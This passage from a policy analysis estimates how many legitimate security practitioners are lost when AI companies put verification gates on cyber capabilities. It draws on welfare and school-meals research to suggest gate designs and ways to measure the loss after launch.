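This way of valuing access already allows for displacement. If half of the lost users switch to another model and are $500 a year worse off, while the other half find nothing suitable and are $1,500 a year worse off, the average loss is $1,000. Multiplying $1,000 by the number of lost users and then halving the result because half of them switched would double-count the benefit of switching.

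The $1,000 should also be net of any subscription fee, since a user who leaves no longer pays it. An analyst can add the company's lost profit on that user as a separate cost. Using lost revenue instead would overstate the loss, because the company also saves the cost of running the model for her.

People who get through the gate lose time. If the application and renewal take two hours in total, and an hour of a practitioner's time is worth $75, the gate costs each of them $150. The yearly cost to legitimate users is then:

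cost = lost users × value of access + users served × hours × hourly value

cost = 4,721 × $1,000 + 5,279 × 2 × $75 = $5.5 million

The people who lose access bear 86% of this cost. An analyst who counted only successful applicants' time would estimate the cost at $0.8 million.

FinCEN (2015), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, left lost customers out of its assessment of a similar rule, a proposal that banks should identify a company's owners before opening an account for it. It assumed that the rule would take customers an extra 15 to 30 minutes per account and valued their time at $22.71 an hour. It left out lost customers because it expected the rule to deter hardly any legitimate ones. That was reasonable for banks, since most companies can't operate without an account and most other countries had similar rules. It would be a poor assumption for an AI gate, because users can often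 switch to another model or manage without one.

### How much is access worth?

No study has measured what a gated security capability is worth to the people who lose it, so the $1,000 is the weakest number in the example. At $75 an hour, it equals about 13 hours of work a year, or 15 minutes a week. That seems low for someone who writes exploits every day and high for someone who already has a good substitute.

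The closest benchmark covers AI chatbots in general. In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 1,908 American users in March. They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The estimated average value was $124.50 a month, or about $1,500 a year, but the median was only about $11 a month, or $137 a year.

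Neither figure can directly replace the $1,000. A tester who can't get through the gate loses one capability but can still use chatbots for everything else, which suggests the loss is worth less. But frequent users and people who used AI at work valued chatbots more, and many security practitioners are both. The payments were also hypothetical, so people might have chosen differently if offered real money.

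The gap between the average and the median is more informative. It exists because a small number of users value these tools far more than most people do, and 12% of those surveyed refused even the highest offer. The cost of a gate could be modest if it turns away mostly typical users, but much higher if it turns away even a few hundred of the people who depend on the capability.

The value of access can also change within months. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the average value rose from $98 a month in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, then fell slightly by July. A new open-weight model could quickly lower the value of access to a gated capability, and a more powerful gated model could raise it.

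### If lost users value access as much as everyone else

Suppose the average practitioner in the example would gain $2,000 a year from access. If we value each lost user's access at $1,000, we are assuming that the gate mainly turns away people with less to gain. The people who stay would have to gain about $2,900 each for the average to be $2,000.

If the gate instead turns away a typical mix of practitioners, each lost user loses $2,000:

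cost = 4,721 × $2,000 + $0.8 million = $10.2 million

The cost nearly doubles, although the gate turns away the same number of people. If those with the most to gain also find the gate hardest to pass, as in the earlier example of Ana and Ben, the cost rises further, to $15 million at $3,000 per lost user.

We can't tell from existing studies which figure is right. Doctors in Kentucky kept checking the database for patients who clearly needed opioids, which suggests that users with a strong need will get through a short check. But when Social Security offices closed, most of the people who stopped applying for disability benefits would have qualified. A gate with a short form and a quick ID check is closer to the Kentucky case, so $1,000 is easier to defend. If a gate requires certificates and client references, $2,000 deserves more weight.

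The table shows how the yearly cost responds to each assumption when the others stay the same.

| Assumption changed | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| None | $5.5 million |
| Loss rate of 25% | $3.6 million |
| Loss rate of 61% | $6.7 million |
| Four hours per person served | $6.3 million |
| Access worth $500 to each lost user | $3.2 million |
| Access worth $2,000 to each lost user | $10.2 million |

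Doubling the value of access adds $4.7 million to the estimate, while moving all four pass rates from their best to their worst values adds $3.1 million. Once an analyst has a rough loss rate, asking lost users what they now do instead will probably improve the estimate more than refining the pass rates.

### The same total can hide an uneven loss

The 47% could be spread very unevenly between people in organisations and independents:

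| Group | Would use it without the gate | Loss rate | Lost | Served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In organisations | 7,000 | 35% | 2,450 | 4,550 |
| Independents | 3,000 | 75% | 2,250 | 750 |
| Total | 10,000 | 47% | 4,700 | 5,300 |

The total cost is still $5.5 million, but independents fall from 30% of users to 14%.

Both loss rates are assumptions. The 35% rate is slightly below the earlier middle value of 40% for regular professionals. The 75% rate is above the range of 26% to 63% for independents doing defensive work, so it is plausible only if the gate's rules exclude many independents, as Anthropic's higher tiers do. If 54% of the independents needed a higher tier and 46% of the others dropped out or failed, the loss rate would be 75%. If individuals could apply for every tier and 46% dropped out or failed, the gate would turn away 1,380 independents instead of 2,250.

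The $5.5 million estimate also uses the same value of access for both groups. Independents may lose more because they can't fall back on an employer's other tools. If losing access costs each independent $2,000 and each employee $1,000, the total rises to $7.7 million. An analyst should therefore report each group's losses next to the total.

### Smaller costs and benefits to other people

The main estimate leaves out several smaller costs to users and the company. The assumptions in this table are also invented, and the last two rows are based on access being worth $1,000 a year to the people who get it.

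| Cost | Assumption | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Time of people who applied but didn't keep access | One hour each for 2,220 people | $0.17 million |
| Reviewing applications | $50 for each of 6,375 complete applications | $0.32 million |
| Waiting for approval | One week for each person served | $0.10 million |
| Work the model still blocks after approval | A tenth of the value of access | $0.53 million |

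Together these costs raise the total from $5.5 million to $6.6 million. They matter less than the value of access, but an analyst comparing two similar gates would need to include them.

The benefits to people who never use the model may be larger. When a tester finds a flaw in widely used software and the maintainer fixes it, everyone who uses the software is safer, but the tester receives little of that benefit. OpenAI says its Codex Security tool contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for critical and high-severity flaws, according to SecurityBrief. That doesn't show how many flaws the lost users would have found, but it suggests that AI-assisted security work can benefit many other people.

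Suppose one in 100 of the lost users would have found a serious flaw during the year, and each fix would have saved other people $50,000. The 47 missed fixes add $2.4 million, bringing the total to $7.9 million before the smaller costs. Someone else might have found some of these flaws soon afterwards, and for those the analyst should count only the harm done during the delay.

These benefits matter especially for the independents. Anthropic's individual applicants include open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, whose work often protects people who don't pay for it.

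Most of the harm from a cyberattack also falls on people other than the AI company and its users. If an analyst counts that harm in what a gate prevents but leaves out the public benefit of the work it stops, the comparison will favour the gate.

### The break-even test

A gate is worth having if:

yearly misuse harm prevented > yearly cost of the gate

The example gate therefore has to prevent more than $5.5 million of harm a year, or $10.2 million if each user turned away loses $2,000. If the analyst includes the smaller costs or the lost benefits to other people, the threshold rises by the amount added.

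A gate can pass this test while turning away nearly half of its legitimate users, because a single attack can cost far more than all those users lose. The 2025 hack of the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK economy about $2.5 billion, by one estimate (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). Computer Weekly gives the same estimate as a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and reports that the attack harmed more than 5,000 other organisations.

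At $5.5 million, the gate would break even if it reduced the yearly chance of a $2.5 billion attack by about 0.22 percentage points, which is like preventing one every 450 years. At $10.2 million, it would need to prevent one about every 245 years. The Jaguar Land Rover attack only illustrates the scale of harm, since a gate on an AI model might not have stopped it.

The low threshold doesn't prove that a gate meets it. Nobody can directly measure a change of 0.22 percentage points in the risk of a rare event, and a company could justify almost any gate by imagining a large enough disaster. The company needs to explain which attackers the gate would stop and why they couldn't do the same damage another way.

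Attackers can switch models just as legitimate users can. If the attackers the gate stops would still do 80% of the damage with an open-weight model, the gate prevents 20% of it. To break even at $5.5 million, the gate would have to stop attackers who would otherwise cause about $28 million of harm a year.

FinCEN used a break-even test for its rule on company accounts because it couldn't estimate how much crime the rule would prevent. It included $10 billion for computer upgrades, a figure it considered implausibly high. Even so, the benefits would exceed the costs if the rule reduced the proceeds of crime, excluding drug sales, by 0.57% a year. The Treasury believed the rule would easily achieve this, but had no measurement to support this belief. The final version appeared in May 2016, in FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions*.

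Using a deliberately high cost is also a sensible precaution for an AI gate. If the gate is still worthwhile when each lost user is assumed to lose $2,000, the analyst doesn't need to know whether the true figure is closer to $1,000.

When the result is less clear, it helps to calculate what HM Treasury calls a switching value, the point at which an option stops being worthwhile. In the Treasury's example, an initial investment of £2 million could rise to about £2.58 million before the project's costs exceeded its benefits. For the example gate, suppose security experts estimate that it prevents $8 million of harm a year. The switching value is about $1,530 per lost user:

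($8 million − $0.8 million) ÷ 4,721 = $1,530

The gate passes if it costs each lost user $1,000 and fails if it costs each one $2,000, so the company needs to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

Passing the test shows only that the gate is better than no gate. A simpler gate might prevent almost as much harm and turn away far fewer people. At a loss rate of 25%, the simpler gate would cost $3.6 million a year, so the stricter gate would be worth choosing only if it prevented at least $1.9 million more harm a year.

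FinCEN made this kind of comparison when it decided which company owners banks should identify. It proposed covering anyone who owned at least 25% of a company's shares and considered lowering the threshold to 10%. The lower threshold would have revealed more owners, but FinCEN rejected it because most of the extra burden would have fallen on legitimate companies, and the benefit to investigators wouldn't have justified that burden.

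## Choose changes that keep more legitimate users

A change to a gate helps only the people who reach the stage it improves. In the worked example, 2,500 of the 4,721 lost users never apply, so a faster review or a better face check would not help them.

### Ask fewer people

Even a small request can turn many people away. *Reducing Ordeals through Automatic Enrollment* (Shepard and Wagner, 2022) studied a health insurance market that stopped enrolling people automatically. Once people had to choose a plan themselves, take-up fell by 33%, about as much as if premiums had risen by 57%.

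An AI company can avoid this kind of loss by narrowing the trigger, so that its safeguards block fewer kinds of request. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 practitioners need only tasks that the company decides to leave open. If the gate would have turned away 47% of them, the narrower trigger keeps about 1,400 more users. Anthropic already leaves everyday security work open to everyone. It said in an earlier version of its help page that this included threat modelling and finding flaws in one's own source code.

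Attackers can use anything the company allows without verification, and a model can't easily tell whether users own the code they want searched. Narrowing the trigger for verification is therefore safest for tasks that help defenders more than attackers, such as writing a patch. It won't help testers who need working exploits, because attackers need them too.

### Promise access before asking for proof

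People are more likely to apply when they know they will qualify. *Closing the Gap* (Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues, 2021) tested this at the University of Michigan, which promised free tuition to high-achieving students from low-income families if it admitted them. Most would have received enough aid to cover tuition anyway, but would normally have learned this only after applying. The promise raised applications from 26% to 68% and enrolment from 12% to 27%.

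That trial couldn't separate the effect of the promise from the effect of hearing about free tuition. *The Power of Certainty* (Burland, Dynarski and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared three kinds of letter in a trial with 1,796 students at 477 schools. One letter promised free tuition in advance. Another described an existing programme that covers tuition for families with incomes up to $65,000 but requires them to prove their income and assets after applying.

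| Letter | Applied | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recruitment material | 35% | 17% |
| Free tuition if the family proves its need | 44% | 18% |
| Free tuition promised in advance | 63% | 26% |

The offer that depended on proof brought in more applications but no detectable increase in enrolment.

The promise cost the university little, because 88% of enrolled students in the other two groups got grants that covered their tuition. Dislike of forms doesn't seem to explain the result, since 98–99% of enrolled students in every group filled in the federal aid form. Burland and colleagues think the students valued certainty. But the promise also lasted four years, while other students had to reapply for aid each year, so the trial can't show how much each feature contributed.

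The university could safely promise free tuition because school-meals records already showed that the students were poor. An AI company could look for users with a public record of security work, such as a credit for finding a flaw, and tell them before they apply that their work qualifies. It should still check their identity before unlocking access, since someone may have stolen the account. The university likewise promised free tuition but not admission, and rejected about two-thirds of the extra applicants.

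A promise of this kind does little for people with no public record. A message that only describes the programme isn't a good substitute, as the California tax-credit trials also showed.

### Let employers apply for their staff

Anthropic and OpenAI both let an employer apply once for all of its staff. If an employer enrols 50 testers this way, 49 of them never have to apply.

The main risk is that the administrator may never apply or may forget to switch the access on. Shepard and Wagner's result suggests that access should start automatically for the security team named in the application, as it already does for everyone on Anthropic's Team plans. A refusal message could also let a blocked employee send her administrator a request with one click.

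Automatic access creates a security risk, because one stolen administrator account could open the capability to many people. Anthropic advises organisations to treat each approval like any other privileged access and not to approve staff who don't do security-related work.

### Use records that already exist

Through direct certification, American schools use records from other welfare programmes to approve some children for free meals without an application. In 2013–14, USDA, the US agriculture department, tested the use of Medicaid records in randomly chosen districts in several places. The share of students certified for free meals rose by 5.9 percentage points in New York City. It rose by 2 points in Florida, which could have been due to chance.

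By 2019–20, more than 1.2 million students had been certified for free meals through Medicaid records, according to Mathematica's *USDA Direct Certification with Medicaid for Free and Reduced-Price Meals (DCM-F/RP) Demonstration*. Automatic approval cost each state between $8,000 and $78,000 in its second year. Schools gave away a larger share of their meals but didn't serve more meals overall. Many of the newly approved children had probably already been paying for school meals, so an AI company should check whether automatic approvals increase use as well as enrolment.

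Schools can also use direct verification, which checks families they have already approved against existing records. *Direct Verification of School Meal Applications with Medicaid Data* (Logan, Cole and Kamara, 2010) reports on a pilot in six states. In its second year, the records confirmed 25.2% of the sampled applications in Indiana but only 1.8% in Georgia, where Medicaid had a lower income limit and officials found the system confusing. Searching the records took staff 5 minutes per application, while getting proof from a family took 71. Districts therefore saved time if the records confirmed more than about 7% of applications (5 ÷ 71).

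Checking records can also protect people who don't answer letters. Logan and colleagues found that records would have confirmed about 14% of 1,993 applications from families who hadn't replied. (Their abstract gives 24%, which doesn't match the counts in their results.) But about half of the districts didn't use the records at all, most often because officials didn't know or understand that they could.

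An AI company could use the same method with credentials that another body has already checked. Anthropic accepts existing certificates and accreditations for Red Team Access, but applicants have to collect them. It asks for links to public registries and certification directories where possible. Its staff could search those sources and ask only for what they can't find.

An impostor could claim a real tester's certificate, so the company would have to confirm that it belongs to the account holder, for example by writing to the address the issuing body has on file. Registries would also miss many legitimate users, such as testers who learned on the job and never took an exam.

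### Why a clearer letter may not be enough

Rewriting a request for proof is cheaper than connecting databases, but there is little evidence that it works. *National School Lunch Program Verification* describes a trial by the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences of a new letter to parents, which used simpler language, pictures and a visual summary of the required documents. Some districts also let parents email photos from a phone.

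The researchers compared 74 districts that used the letter with 82 that didn't, and detected no effect on replies. The estimated increase was 2.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 7.1% to a rise of 11.3%, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

A follow-up, OES's *National School Lunch Program Eligibility Verification*, tested sending the letters soon after families applied instead of in October. Among 3,391 applicants, the reply rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, which again could have been chance. It rose in three districts and fell in Los Angeles, and the researchers don't know why.

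In USDA's *Study of Nonresponse to the School Meals Application Verification Process (Summary)* (2021), the most common reason households gave for not replying was that they thought they already had, which 28% reported. A clearer letter can't help these families. An AI company could prevent this misunderstanding by telling applicants immediately which documents it has received and which are missing.

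### Offer another way to pass the identity check

Los Angeles County made a check easier to pass without removing it. Food stamp applicants had to complete an interview, which the county scheduled without asking when they were free. In 2018–19, the county rejected a third of applications submitted through one large website because the applicant missed the interview, and only 6.5% because the applicant didn't qualify.

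*Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 64,798 applications. Three-quarters of the applicants, chosen at random, got a phone number they could call for an interview at a time that suited them. Approvals within 30 days rose by 6.2 percentage points from 48.9%, and approvals within five days rose from 14% to 28%. After five months, the gap in approvals between the two groups had shrunk to 2.2 points because some people in the control group reapplied or were approved late.

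The county still interviewed everyone, and the gains came entirely from applicants who appeared eligible. Dropping the interview might have helped less. Giannella and colleagues cite a study in which dropping interviews had no effect on approvals, perhaps because caseworkers also use them to help people correct mistakes.

Someone who fails a face check at an AI gate could show her passport to trained staff on a video call at a time she chooses. Staff in Andhra Pradesh were similarly able to override a failed biometric check. Anthropic's help form for failed checks is a step in this direction.

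A second verification route always reduces security somewhat, because attackers can try it too. Suppose the face check stops 90 of 100 impostors, and all 90 then try a video call that stops half of them. The gate now admits 55 impostors instead of 10. If the call stopped 90% of them, the gate would still admit 19.

### Give some access during the review

Some users leave because they can't wait for a decision. Anthropic reduces this loss by letting applicants for a higher tier use a lower tier they qualify for while they wait. OpenAI reviews requests before it enables access. None of these trials tested provisional access, but American schools similarly approve families first and check a sample later.

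A wrongly approved school lunch costs a few dollars, but an attacker may need a powerful model for only a few days, so provisional access should cover only the less dangerous tasks. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. This helps it withdraw an attacker's access, but it can't undo an attack. Provisional access also does little for a tester who needs exploits, since the lower tier doesn't cover them.

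### Explain refusals

Unless Anthropic tells rejected applicants what the problem was, they have to guess what to correct. The company has published general reasons for refusal, including the nature of an organisation's work, its legal environment and whom it ultimately serves. Anthropic also advises applicants who try again to check that they used the right account and type of verification.

Detailed reasons for a rejection can also show attackers how to pass. A company can limit this risk by telling users about administrative faults, such as a broken link or an expired certificate, while keeping its fraud signals secret. OpenAI refuses to explain failed identity checks, which protects its signals, but a user whose photo was blurred may never find out why she failed.

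### Keep people enrolled by default

When people in one low-income group in Massachusetts missed a health insurance payment, the state moved them to a free plan instead of ending their cover. *Can Automatic Retention Improve Health Insurance Market Outcomes?* (McIntyre, Shepard and Wagner, 2021) estimates that this kept about 14% of the group's members enrolled each year.

The state didn't randomise the policy, so the researchers compared this group with slightly richer people who had no free plan. They also couldn't tell how many people would soon have returned on their own. But the size of the payment clearly wasn't the only obstacle. When one plan's monthly premium rose from $0 to $3, the state had to move 24% of its members in a single month.

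McIntyre and colleagues found little sign that automatic retention wasted money on people who had found other insurance. Duplicate cover affected 3.6% of people around the time of a switch, compared with 3.1% of all members.

The policy worked only because there was a free plan to move people to. An AI gate needs an equivalent, such as a lower tier for users who miss a renewal. When an organisation tries to add a 76th Red Team user, Anthropic could also refuse that user instead of cutting off all the organisation's workspaces. It has already moved existing members to its new programme without asking them to reapply.

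Default renewal is riskier for accounts that nobody uses, since their owners may not notice if someone steals them. A company could renew active accounts automatically and ask the owners of unused ones to verify again.

### The case against an easier gate

Any change that makes a gate easier to pass may also let in more attackers. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company's checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and OpenAI combines them with other safeguards. A company whose other safeguards are weaker can't safely loosen its gate as much.

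A verified account is worth stealing because the thief doesn't have to pass the gate. Suppose thieves take over 5 of 5,000 verified accounts each year. Requiring hardware keys might cut this to 1 but cause 500 users to leave, or 125 for each theft prevented. That could still be worthwhile if one stolen account could do enormous damage.

A company that relies on certificates and employers also repeats their mistakes. Someone could register a firm, wait a year and forge a client reference. Anthropic wants the name on the evidence to match the applicant's, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. These rules make forgery harder but also create more work for honest applicants.

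Simplifying the application also raises the total cost of review, because more people complete it. At $50 each, reviewing 1,500 more applications would cost $75,000, much less than the $1.5 million that access would be worth if all those users got it. Longer waits may matter more, since Anthropic's Red Team reviews are already behind schedule. The Los Angeles phone line handled three to four times as many calls, but the county had hired extra caseworkers during the pandemic. If a company simplifies its form without adding reviewers, users who would have given up on the old form may give up while waiting for a review instead.

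### Compare two designs

To compare gates, an analyst can calculate how many legitimate users each one loses for every illegitimate user it stops:

ratio = legitimate users lost ÷ illegitimate users stopped

In the 2021 school-meals study, the ratio of eligible to ineligible households removed depends heavily on which households the analyst counts. Of every 100 households asked for proof, 44 lost their benefits because they didn't reply. Interviews suggested that about 28 of them qualified for cheaper meals and 16 didn't, a ratio of 1.7. Another 15 households replied but still lost their benefits. If none of those qualified, the check removed 31 ineligible households in total, and the ratio falls to 0.9.

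The study covered 20 large districts that weren't a random sample, and the checks focused on applications likely to contain errors. USDA notes that ineligible families were probably more common among these applications than among all approved ones. Checking every family would therefore probably give a worse ratio, and the ratio for an AI gate could be far worse because so few of its users are attackers.

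The next table compares three invented gates for 10,000 legitimate users and 100 attackers.

| Gate | Legitimate users lost | Attackers stopped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short form and ID check | 3,000 | 60 | 50 |
| B: A plus proof of past work, which applicants must supply | 4,700 | 70 | 67 |
| C: B, but staff search public records for the proof first | 3,800 | 70 | 54 |

Moving from gate A to gate B loses 1,700 more legitimate users and stops only 10 more attackers, or 170 users for each extra attacker. Comparing the gates' overall ratios understates this loss, because B's looks only slightly worse than A's. If access is worth $1,000 to each lost user, B is the better choice only if the 10 extra attackers would do more than $170,000 of harm each, on average.

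Gate C stops as many attackers as B and loses 900 fewer legitimate users, so it is better unless the searches cost more than those users would gain. Moving from A to C loses 80 legitimate users for each extra attacker stopped, which lowers the break-even harm to $80,000, not counting the cost of the searches.

The gate with the lowest ratio isn't always the best. A gate that loses 10 legitimate users and stops one attacker has a ratio of 10, but leaves the other 99 attackers free to use the capability. Attackers who do the same damage with another model shouldn't count as stopped. If half of the 10 extra attackers that gate B blocks would do this, moving from A to B turns away 340 more legitimate users for each additional attacker actually stopped.

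## Measure the loss after launch and check a claimed figure

Once a gate is running, its provider can replace most of the forecast with measurements. An auditor or regulator can ask for the same data to check any figure the provider has published.

### Record every step, starting with the block

The provider should start each user's record when a safeguard first blocks her, not when she opens the application form. The record needs the date of that block and whether the block message named the programme. It also needs the dates she opened the form, submitted it, sent each document, tried the identity check, got a decision and first used the capability.

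NIST (2025), the US standards agency, recommends similar records for identity checks. It separates people who fail a check from people who abandon it without failing, and suggests tracking failures at each step, completion times and requests for redress. These measures leave out people who never start the check and count impostors along with legitimate users, so they aren't enough to calculate a loss rate.

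NIST suggests that organisations look for groups that do badly by comparing results across details they already hold, such as region or age, instead of collecting more personal data. An AI company could compare individuals with organisations, or one subscription plan with another.

### Estimate how many blocked users were legitimate

Suppose safeguards block 20,000 people in a month. Reviewers examine the requests and account histories of 400 randomly chosen blocked users, with names removed. They judge 300 to be clearly legitimate and 20 clearly not, and can't classify the other 80. Between 75% and 95% of the blocked users, or 15,000 to 19,000 people, are then legitimate.

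Sampling error widens the range by only 2 to 4 percentage points at each end. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 80 unclear cases, so contacting those users would reduce it more than reviewing another 400 cases.

### Follow the people who never apply

After 30 days, the provider can contact a random sample of legitimate blocked users who haven't applied and ask what they did about the task. They may have dropped it, done it by hand or used another model.

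Many of the people contacted won't answer, and those who do may be unusual. Replies from 160 of 200 people are therefore more useful than replies from 400 of 5,000. The provider should choose a small sample and spend its money on reaching nearly everyone in it.

### Review a sample of refusals again

An agency or company can estimate wrongful refusals by taking a random sample of refusals and having new reviewers decide them again without knowing the original result. Mixing in some approved applications stops the reviewers from guessing that result. This method is better than counting appeals, which are a poor guide because many people who could appeal don't.

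American states already review a statistical sample each month of households whose food stamp benefits they denied, suspended or ended, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. The agency's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2024) reports a national error rate of 44.52% for these cases in fiscal year 2023.

The 44.52% rate also covers late decisions and faulty notices, so it isn't the share of households that should have kept or received benefits. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* explains that an unclear notice counts as an error even when the state was right to deny the benefit. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, nevertheless took rates above 50% in 14 states to mean that those states had wrongfully denied or cut off more than half of eligible applicants and participants.

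An AI company can avoid this confusion by recording separately whether the first reviewer followed the rules, whether the applicant was legitimate and whether the explanation was clear. Suppose 20 of 200 sampled refusals broke the company's rules and turned away legitimate users. Another 50 followed the rules but also turned away legitimate users, such as bug bounty hunters who work alone. The company would have broken its rules in 10% of refusals, but 35% of the people it refused would have been legitimate.

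### Measure the total loss with a staggered rollout

Step records show where people leave, but not how many would have used the capability without the gate. To find that out, the provider has to compare users who face the gate with similar users who don't.

In a staggered rollout, the provider randomly chooses which accounts get the gate first, and the others keep open access for a few more weeks. Price changes and new models affect both groups, so they can't explain a difference between the two. If colleagues could borrow each other's access, the provider should assign whole organisations to one group.

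In this invented example, the provider assigns 8,000 individual accounts at random and compares use of the capability in weeks 5 to 8.

| | Gate from week 1 | Gate from week 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Used the capability | 590 | 1,050 |
| Legitimate users among them, from a review | 580 | 1,000 |

The two groups are the same size, so:

loss rate = 1 − (580 ÷ 1,000) = 42%

With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 47%, not counting any mistakes in the review. Without the review, the loss would appear to be 44%, because the open group contains more attackers.

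Suppose 700 legitimate users in the first group applied and 580 got access. The provider would conclude from its application records alone that it had lost 17% of the group's legitimate users. But about 1,000 would have used the capability without the gate, so roughly 300 never applied.

This design measures the loss one to two months after launch, so it misses people who will fail a yearly renewal. It also can't show where the lost users went, and it leaves half the accounts open to attackers for eight weeks. That risk may be acceptable for a capability that was already open to everyone, but not for one the provider considers too dangerous to release without checks.

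### Learn from random offers of help

When the gate already applies to everyone, the provider can randomly select half of the people who haven't applied and offer them a call with someone who will fill in the form with them.

Suppose a service offers help to a random half of 4,000 legitimate blocked users. After 60 days, 30% of those offered help have access, compared with 22% of the others. The offer therefore got an additional 160 of the 2,000, or 8%, through the gate. This 8% is not the loss rate, because 70% of the people offered help still have no access and some of them may not want it.

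The same trial can be used to estimate what access is worth to people the gate would otherwise keep out, which was the weakest number in the cost estimate. If the offer of help raised the share of people admitted by 8 percentage points and the average number of tasks completed with the capability by 0.4, each additional person admitted completed about five tasks (0.4 ÷ 0.08). This assumes that the offer increased use only by getting people through the gate. The result applies only to people who got access because of the offer, who may not be typical of everyone the gate keeps out. In the Pennsylvania food stamp trial, people who enrolled because of a letter or help by phone were less needy than those who enrolled without either.

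### Exempt some low-risk users at random

A provider can measure the loss long after launch with a temporary exemption. It selects blocked users who pose little risk, such as those with years of ordinary use, and lifts the gate for a few hundred of them, chosen at random, for 30 days. It then compares their use with that of the low-risk users who still face the gate.

*Buy Baits and Consumer Sophistication* (Rodemeier, 2020) reports a similarly structured trial with more than 600,000 shoppers at a large European furniture retailer. Some got a discount automatically, while others had to find a code and enter it at checkout. Even with a reminder, shoppers who needed the code were 20 percentage points less likely to get the discount.

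An exemption measures the loss only among low-risk users. If the provider treats only salaried employees as low-risk, it will learn nothing about freelancers. Some exempt users may also do a year's work during the open month, which would make the loss look too large. The provider should keep the selection rule secret and continue to monitor exempt accounts, because an attacker who knew the rule could build a harmless-looking history to qualify.

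### Why surveys of intention mislead

People are bad at predicting whether they would complete a verification process, so asking them is unreliable, although it takes much less work than measuring completion. Tasoff and Letzler (2014), in *Everyone believes in redemption*, asked students how likely they were to post a form to claim a reward. The students expected to do so at least 79% of the time, according to Rodemeier's summary, but only 30% did.

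Tasoff and Letzler then tried three ways of closing this 49-point gap. Telling people how few earlier participants had claimed reduced it by 7 points and reminding them of the deadline reduced it by 8, but neither reduction was statistically significant. Making the form easier to send reduced it by a statistically significant 26 points.

All three changes increased the number of people who claimed, but none had a detectable effect on what people expected to do. A survey of intentions could therefore produce nearly the same result for an easy gate and a hard one, so it can't reliably show even which is better.

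Rodemeier's shoppers made the same mistake with their own money. They were about as likely to buy when the discount required a code as when it was automatic, even though many then failed to claim it. They were much better at predicting whether they would forget, so their main error was to underestimate the hassle of claiming.

This overconfidence has no standard correction. In an earlier experiment by Ericson, which Rodemeier also describes, students had to remember to send an email five months later. They expected to send it at least 76% of the time and 53% did, a gap less than half as large. Security professionals who need a capability for work may predict their behaviour better than students claiming a small reward. But if 80% of them say they would verify, the implied 20% loss is more likely to be a minimum than a fair estimate.

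### Use a sludge audit to find the cause

A sludge audit is a structured check of how hard a procedure is to get through. Sixteen teams from 14 countries have tried a method developed by the government of New South Wales in Australia. As OECD's *Spotting the sludge* explains, they work through these steps:

1. List everything a person has to do, from finding the service to getting a final result.
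2. Estimate how long each action takes.
3. Score how difficult each action is, using a scale designed for that type of task, such as gathering documents.
4. Look for embarrassment, distrust and accessibility problems, and for groups whose route is different.

One team audited account recovery for gov.br, the login for more than 4,800 Brazilian government services. Users make over 105 million recovery requests a year, and many were dropping out. The OECD's *Reducing friction in public services* reports that the team traced the problem to a message near the end of the process that gave the wait as 48 hours, when it was actually under 30 minutes. The team planned to show live waiting times instead.

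After another audit, New South Wales rewrote its messages to builders and other tradespeople applying for licences. The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’* reports that follow-up enquiries fell by 32% and about 3,000 more people a year now get their licences sooner. Fewer enquiries don't prove that more people finished the application, so an AI company that fixes a problem after an audit should measure the fix's effect on access.

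Staff who designed a gate are poor judges of how hard it is to get through. In *System wide regulatory and customer transformation*, a talk published by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a director at a state heritage agency described an employee from another team at the agency who tried to nominate an item for the heritage register. The employee found the process nearly impossible to navigate. An AI company could pay a freelance tester and an engineer at a large firm to submit real applications, and watch where each gets stuck.

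### Signs that a claimed figure is wrong

An outsider can often spot a faulty figure by asking whom it counts.

1. **The figure covers only people who started.** In the rollout example, 83% of legitimate applicants got access, but the gate still turned away 42% of legitimate users.

2. **The provider treats leaving as a sign of guilt.** Suppose 1,000 people start an identity check and 200 fail or give up. If the provider labels 150 of them as suspected fraudsters and removes them from the count, the failure rate falls from 20% to 6%. It needs evidence for that label beyond the fact that they didn't finish. In the school-meals case study, just over half of the families who didn't reply had qualified for the benefit they lost.

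3. **The figure comes from the company selling the identity check.** A supplier's conversion rate, meaning the share of people who finish, may start at its own camera page and include customers opening bank accounts, who have a strong reason to persist. The provider should report results for its own users, counting each person once.

4. **Nobody has counted people in unsupported regions.** Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 legitimate users live in countries where the company sells its models but doesn't offer verification. If 60% of the other 8,500 get access, the company may report a loss of 40%, but the true loss is 49%.

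5. **The provider blames the gate for every fall in use.** Suppose a rival launched a new model during the rollout, and the number of legitimate users in the open group fell from 1,150 to 1,000. If the gated group also started at 1,150 and fell to 580, a before-and-after count would give a loss of 50% instead of 42%. Growing demand would cause the opposite error and could hide the loss completely.

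### What a provider can publish

AI companies publish some enrolment numbers, but these can't show how many people the companies turn away. They could publish much more without making the gate easier to cheat.

| Safe to publish | Share only with an auditor or regulator |
|---|---|
| Number of people blocked, and the estimated share who were legitimate | Exact patterns that trigger a block |
| Share of legitimate blocked users with access after 30 days | Estimated share of impostors who get through |
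| Number of people who remain after each stage | Pass rates by type of ID, issuing country or supplier |
| Median waiting time, and the wait that one in ten applicants exceeds | Signals that send an application to a human reviewer |
| Share of sampled refusals that were wrong | Fraud evidence behind individual refusals |
| Loss rates for broad groups, such as individuals and organisations | Rule for choosing low-risk users for an exemption |

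If 2,500 people leave before applying, publishing that number doesn't help an attacker pass the identity check. An attacker could use a table of pass rates by type of ID, though, because it might reveal which document to forge. The provider can reduce the risk by rounding the figures, publishing them a few months late and leaving out very small groups.

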